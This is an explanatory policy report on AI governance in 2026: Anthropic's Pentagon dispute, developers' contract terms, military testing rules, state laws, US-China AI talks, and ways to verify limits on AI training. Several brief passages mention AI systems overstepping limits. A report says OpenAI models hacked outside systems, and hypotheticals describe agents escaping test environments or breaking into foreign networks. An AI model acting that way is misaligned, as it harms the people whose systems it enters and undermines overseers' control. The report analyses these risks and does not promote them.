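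On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

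At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts and subcontracts under the 2018 law, but the California ruling against the wider bans still stands. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its two limits, because the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The lawsuits will decide only how severely the government can punish a company for refusing its terms.

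### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It published parts of the contract and, after public criticism, added a stronger clause on surveillance in early March. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to classified work for any lawful government purpose. In February 2025, Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems shortly before Anthropic's deadline.

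| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the ban | Prohibited | Mass surveillance prohibited | None |
| OpenAI, published terms | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited, in line with existing law | Runs in the cloud with OpenAI's own safeguards and cleared staff |
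| Google, reported terms | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | No veto, and must help adjust safety filters on request |
| xAI, reported terms | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | None reported |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it changes with Pentagon policy. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control in some situation, OpenAI's prohibition would no longer apply there. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone.

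That criticism overlooks that OpenAI may be able to detect or block a prohibited use, because it runs its safeguards itself and keeps its models in the cloud instead of installing them on weapons. Anthropic had stricter terms but no means of checking compliance. It is hard to say which arrangement protects people better without knowing how OpenAI would respond if the Pentagon asked it to remove a filter during a war.

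Under its reported terms, Google must adjust its filters at the customer's request. This leaves it little ability to enforce the promise about use, which remains mostly a statement of intent.

### The Pentagon's own checks

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each attack, so an officer who decides where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon, knowing how it behaves, could meet the standard.

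The directive also requires realistic testing, and most new autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check that the design allows for human judgement and that there is a plan for testing.
2. Before the weapon enters service, a similar group, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research, checks that it has performed as intended in realistic conditions and that operators have proper training.

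The review requirement tightens scrutiny on paper, but it has large gaps. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt, so a drone that follows a target its pilot picked would normally not need review. Some systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision are also exempt. Software that recommends targets, such as Maven, can also go unreviewed, although it contributed to the mistaken strike in Minab.

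The AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 loosens scrutiny. In a section that rejects "Utopian Idealism", it requires "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. It also sets up a way to waive requirements that do not come from statute, which could include many of the Pentagon's own testing rules. The memo leaves Directive 3000.09 in place, but its 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time for the testing the directive describes. The directive also requires two senior reviews, so a model can meet the target only if it is for office work or another use the directive doesn't cover.

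Hegseth had already weakened the office that would catch the resulting mistakes. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, oversees tests of major weapons in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work elsewhere in the Pentagon and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cuts did not halve testing. But the services want their programmes to succeed, and the office existed to give a second opinion.

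The saving equals about 2% of the administration's fiscal 2026 request for AI and autonomy, spending the office would have to examine.

Congress, by contrast, has modestly tightened scrutiny of military AI. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires only that the Pentagon notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to create a team to develop a common method of assessing AI models, which will help only if the Pentagon gives the team enough staff and access.

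The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would permit a robotics command. That would not by itself tighten or loosen review, and the directive would still cover the command's weapons. But a command with its own purchasing powers would face pressure to field many drones quickly, and a smaller testing office would have to evaluate them. Congress could tighten scrutiny much more by writing the directive's two reviews into law, because the Pentagon could not then waive or rewrite them on its own.

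### Can a large customer raise standards?

The Pentagon did raise standards at Anthropic in one area, security. It vetted the company for 18 months before granting a top-secret facility clearance. Claude also had to meet the highest government security requirements for unclassified cloud services. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it. A supplier that wants the contract has to pass these checks, and the resulting security improvements may also benefit its other customers.

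In a reversal of the usual roles, the seller, Anthropic, warned that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons, and the buyer, the Pentagon, insisted on the right to use it in them anyway. The Pentagon could fairly reply that having this right doesn't mean it plans to use it, and that its directive would require tests first. That reply would be more convincing if the Pentagon had strengthened its testing office before removing suppliers' limits.

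The record since 2025 therefore supports both claims about large customers, but for different safeguards. The Pentagon has demanded more protection against spies and hackers, which directly serves its own interests, but fewer restrictions on what it may do itself. The people those restrictions would protect, such as Americans under surveillance or civilians near a target, take no part in the contract negotiations.

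Money alone gives the Pentagon little power over the largest developers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion, so a contract worth at most $100 million a year is about 0.2% of that. Mowshowitz reports that the company's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Commercial growth made it much easier for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon.

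The label put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the contract alone. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 corporate customers had contacted the company, worried about the consequences of working with it. A $3 billion loss would be 30 times the contract's yearly value. Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate because it was seeking the court's protection, but it also warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

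Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open discussion of AI's dangers. CCIA, a trade body that supported Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeal ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk. There is no proof that fear made any developer drop a limit. OpenAI and Google may simply have wanted the work, and xAI reportedly agreed before the label existed.

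Developers also have some leverage when their models are hard to replace. By April 2026, weeks after the ban, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, and Amodei was discussing further cooperation with the White House. The California court had by then suspended the government-wide ban, so the agencies were allowed but not required to use the model. A developer with a less capable model would have had less leverage, and so would Anthropic if a rival with fewer limits caught up.

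One company's refusal is a weak safeguard because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. A requirement in the Pentagon's contracts would apply to every supplier at once. This can work quickly, as it did when a single clause about lawful use in the January memo changed the terms for the whole industry. The Pentagon could require published error rates or independent tests in the same way before a model helps select targets.

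## Can governments still impose or agree on safety measures?

Governments can still impose safety measures on AI companies. American states now require frontier developers to disclose more, and Illinois will also require audits, but no American law limits how fast a company may build stronger models. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have set no limits.

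### A promise without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that they accepted:

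1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

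The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also does not limit how fast developers can move, and in Gan's model such an accord does not slow the race between them.

The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and the terms Mascellino describes do not require anyone to publish them. This matters because the main difficulty may be getting executives to listen. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A strong board committee could help get executives to act on such warnings, but a weak one would do nothing with them, and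 outsiders wouldn't know.

The signatories disagreed about what the accord was for. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws.

Rivalry with China was an explicit reason for keeping the rules light. Three days before the signing, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He accused those calling for a slowdown of wanting to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports.

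The administration had taken a similar approach in June, when Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. On his first day in office, he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which required developers to share safety test results. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the June order as a full circle, although developers may now decline. Around the time of that order, Sacks wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and linked this to winning the race, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

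### Laws that bind

New York, California and Illinois have gone further than the White House. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the details for New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives those for Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
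| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year |

These laws are stricter than the accord because a state can take a company to court, but the fines are small for a large developer. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its annualised rate of $47 billion. The embarrassment of a public violation would probably harm a large developer more than the fine.

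The governors of California and New York both blocked tougher rules that their legislatures had passed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he feared "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that provision removed and the law brought closer to the one California had enacted, to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

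Newsom's reason was to protect an industry, and Hochul's was to match another state. Neither reason was that a rival would win if the state regulated. Illinois then revived the audits that Newsom had rejected, so the states have not simply competed to have the weakest rules.

The federal government uses the argument about rivals against the states. A December 2025 executive order described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. The White House (2026) has since proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, which Congress had not enacted by July. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the three state laws stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

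Europe's clearest retreat is its delay of the strict duties that the EU's AI Act sets for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed those duties by 16 months for some systems, to December 2027, and by 12 months for others, to August 2028.

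The European Commission gave two reasons. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, argued that European companies were "held back by layers of rigid rules". The second reason concerns the competitiveness of Europe's economy as a whole and has little to do with who builds the most capable model.

The delay also leaves in place the Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine those developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $1.4 billion for a company of Anthropic's size. On paper, these rules are far more expensive to break than any American rule. The Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for defence.

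### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research on its own successors. The tools would let governments choose later whether to slow down.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and set out a detailed plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. The law would also impose a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

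How much the wait would slow a developer depends on how useful the new model is for research. If a model multiplies the speed of research by s, then:

extra delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose a developer would otherwise take 180 days to build each new generation, and each new model doubles research speed as soon as it is available. A 90-day wait would add 45 days, for a total of 225. If the new model instead made research ten times as fast, the same wait would add 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect on ordinary progress and the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development, which is what Amodei wants to slow.

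The main drawback is that a rival that did not have to wait could catch up. By the same calculation, a rival 90 days behind would gain 45 days per generation in the first case and draw level after two. Amodei acknowledged in September that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). His plan needs either a comfortable lead or a way to bind Chinese developers too.

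Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the September call. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors.

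Safety rules could favor the largest AI developers. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford resident evaluators and lawyers that a start-up can't. Officials would also have to learn from the leading developers what makes a training run dangerous, so those developers would influence how the rules define a dangerous run. If the government set the threshold for one too low, it could stop newcomers from ever catching up.

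The best reply is that the burden falls mainly on the leading companies. Only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait, and its competitors could use those weeks to catch up. Rules can also spare small companies, as state laws do in California and New York, where the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Capture would be more likely if incumbents chose the auditors or wrote the tests. By that standard, the accord that Sacks welcomed is more vulnerable to capture than Amodei's plan, because the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards among themselves.

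None of this shows that Amodei's motives are pure, but Congress could adopt the wait and the outside testing regardless, without letting the companies help choose the testers.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI in some form each time. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials argued that such talks would serve the United States, even while competing with China, by offering insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

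The September summit in Washington produced the most agreement. The United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The work on military communications got less attention but may matter more for escalation, because it involves the people who would have to interpret an unexpected move by the other side's forces.

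The two governments did not quite agree even on the name. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government's statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would count as incidents for the incident channel or what each side would have to report. By mid-November neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

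Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union offer a better model. The two countries opened a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 on when to use it. Each had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained event that might involve a nuclear detonation, and to give notice of certain missile launches planned in the other's direction. A similar agreement for AI might list the events that countries must report, such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's networks without orders. Without such a list, an official who discovers an embarrassing failure can decide that it doesn't have to be reported.

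Trump rejected closer cooperation on the day the summit's results came out, telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) still described him as refusing joint work despite the progress at the summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, objected instead to any drift from dialogue towards "global governance".

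Trump's reason is weaker than it looks. Sharing a model's design would help a follower, but a warning that an agent has escaped its test environment reveals little. A large lead should also make caution easier, because the leader can give up some of that lead for safety and remain ahead. If the lead is as thin as the public rankings suggest, the claim of "leading by a lot" is false and can't support his position. Kratsios's objection is stronger, since a state can reasonably refuse to let an international body control its industry while still exchanging test methods.

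The administration's policy was softer than the president's remarks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI but accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account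 describes no specific safety mechanism. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders as taking opposite positions.

That contrast is somewhat too favorable to Xi. The side that is behind usually has more to gain from common rules, and it can ask for them in general terms without giving anything up. China has also declined to endorse some documents on military AI written by other states.

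Chip controls continue to strain the relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs among the threats to the progress made so far. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Her description fits what happened in 2026, when the governments agreed on steps that did not reduce either side's capabilities.

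### Military AI

The most specific commitment on AI between the United States and China dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree to inspections or mention software that detects an attack or advises a leader. The statement rules out a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself, which neither government appeared to want, but leaves open how much a leader may rely on AI in the minutes before deciding.

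Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and produced general language on nuclear risks but no detailed arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked an expert group in Geneva to draft elements of a possible agreement by the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can stop it from opening negotiations on a ban. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

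States that want a treaty have therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution but resolutions are not binding. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on autonomous weapons. The United States, which has the world's largest military budget, voted in favour. A similar resolution passed the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025 with nearly as much support, 156 to 5, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against.

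A separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI has lost support among the major powers too:

| Summit | Countries endorsing the main document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Reuters (2026) reported that Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among the countries that signed a non-binding declaration in A Coruña. It covers matters such as human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. Ukraine accepted these principles even though it is using AI in a war for survival.

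The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries carry on. This is direct evidence, from someone who did sign, that competition makes agreement harder. Competition doesn't explain every refusal, since the Trump administration also objects to international rules on AI that have no military content.

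### What could an inspector check?

An agreement between rivals needs a way to detect cheating, or each side will suspect the other and prepare to cheat as well. The physical equipment used for AI is fairly easy to observe, but the software is not.

Chips are the best starting point for inspection. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner claims. They could also identify data centres in satellite images by their size, cooling equipment and power lines, and check electricity use. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of recent years, draws about 0.7 kilowatts by itself and roughly twice that with its share of servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and a government would struggle to hide it. A cluster of 5,000 would be easier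 to hide because it needs only about 7 megawatts, which a large factory might use.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether anyone has used them for a forbidden training run:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on, a short code that changes if the model changes but doesn't reveal its contents.
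2. The developer hands over records of its training runs at a site that both sides trust.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the records are true.
4. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden project by checking a small random sample of chips. If the project uses 1% of a country's registered chips, they need to sample about 230 to have a 90% chance of hitting at least one. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the share stays at 1%. But if the registered stock grows from one million chips to ten million and the forbidden project stays at 10,000, its share falls to 0.1% and inspectors need to sample about 2,300.

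Growth in use also makes cheating easier to hide. A large part of reinforcement learning is a model producing answers, which from outside looks much like serving customers. A data centre that serves millions of people could set aside some of its chips for training without changing its power bill. If governments ever reach an agreement, somebody will also have to update, replace or leave unchecked every chip sold today without a way to store fingerprints.

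More efficient training methods would also make a limit on chip numbers harder to enforce. If the computing power needed to train the same model halved each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need 12,500 after three years. The limit would have to keep falling, and smaller clusters of chips are easier to hide.

Once a model exists, inspectors can do little about copies. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) fits on a pocket-sized drive if each parameter takes up one byte. If a developer has published a model for download, anyone can copy it, and governments can't use a treaty to recall it.

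Weapon settings are even harder to verify. A drone that waits for a person to approve each target may differ from one that doesn't by only one line of software, and its owner could switch off the approval step hours after an inspection. Inspectors can check hardware, such as the number of drones or whether they can carry explosives, but limits on hardware would also restrict weapons under full human control.

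| What to check | How an inspector could check it | How spread changes the task | How secrecy changes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, spot checks | More owners and more smuggling routes | Secret domestic factories would leave gaps in the register |
| Large data centres | Satellites, power use, visits | Larger sites are easier to see, but there are more of them | Hard to hide, though armies may refuse visits |
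| Training runs | Fingerprints, records, repeated tests | Ordinary use provides cover | Developers fear that inspectors will steal their methods |
| Copies of models | Almost nothing works | Each download makes control harder | A stolen or hidden copy leaves little trace |
| Weapon settings | Tests at one moment only | More units to test, each easy to change | Armies will not show an enemy how their weapons choose targets |

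Secrecy is both a political and a technical problem. An inspection detailed enough to prove compliance may also help a rival copy a model or defeat a weapon. Fingerprints are an attempt to prove compliance without exposing such secrets, but the two governments would first have to trust the chips and the people who read the fingerprints.

### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is one of the clearest successes of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the 1991 deadline. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and continuously monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country.

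The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, after years of rising American military spending and new missile deployments by both sides in Europe, so a build-up doesn't make agreement impossible. Some historians think the American missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate, while others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to cut costs and end the confrontation. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

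The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people under the cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the leak until 1992. States later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspections might expose defence and business secrets.

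Limits on missiles are easier to verify than limits on biological weapons. A missile is large, has one purpose and comes from a known factory, whereas a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and the difference lies in what its staff intend and do. Data centres are easy to find, as missiles are, but inspectors would have more difficulty checking what runs inside them or how an autonomous weapon is set.

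An AI agreement would be even harder to verify than the comparison with missiles suggests. The 1987 treaty banned all the missiles it covered, so finding a single one proved a violation. Nobody proposes to ban all AI chips, and an agreement that allows millions of them for civilian work would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same chips.

### What has growth changed?

**Limits on speed** have become harder to agree on. Waiting longer costs a leading developer more revenue than it would have a few years ago, and close competitors could overtake it in the meantime. Leaders have cited rivalry as a reason to avoid limits or as an obstacle to them, as Trump did in September and Brekelmans did in February. Growth has also made it harder to limit models that anyone can download, because there are more copies and more people able to run them.

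**Limits on autonomous weapons** have probably become harder to agree on as well, though growth is only part of the cause. Armies that have bought many of these weapons have more to give up, and other armies have seen in Ukraine what AI guidance can do. But the change in the American vote in 2025 also reflects the new administration's general dislike of international rules. A different president could reverse the vote without any change in the budget.

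**Disclosure and audits** have become easier to impose. The largest developers can afford them, and as revenues grow, more companies pass the $500 million threshold at which the state laws apply. Public failures have also made it awkward to oppose basic reporting. In 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring yearly audits, two years after California's governor vetoed such a requirement, even though the industry was by then far larger and lobbying harder.

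The largest data centres have become easier to find because the biggest clusters, once the size of a warehouse, now need their own power supply. Growth helps verification only in this way, and only for as long as the most capable models need such clusters.

Agreements on **human control of nuclear launches** and **crisis hotlines** look about as achievable as before. Neither measure requires either side to buy less or build more slowly, so larger budgets give neither a reason to refuse. The nuclear promise was impossible to verify in 2024 and still is. A hotline needs only staff and a definition of what counts as an incident. Officials could settle both measures at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are likely to meet again, according to The Straits Times.
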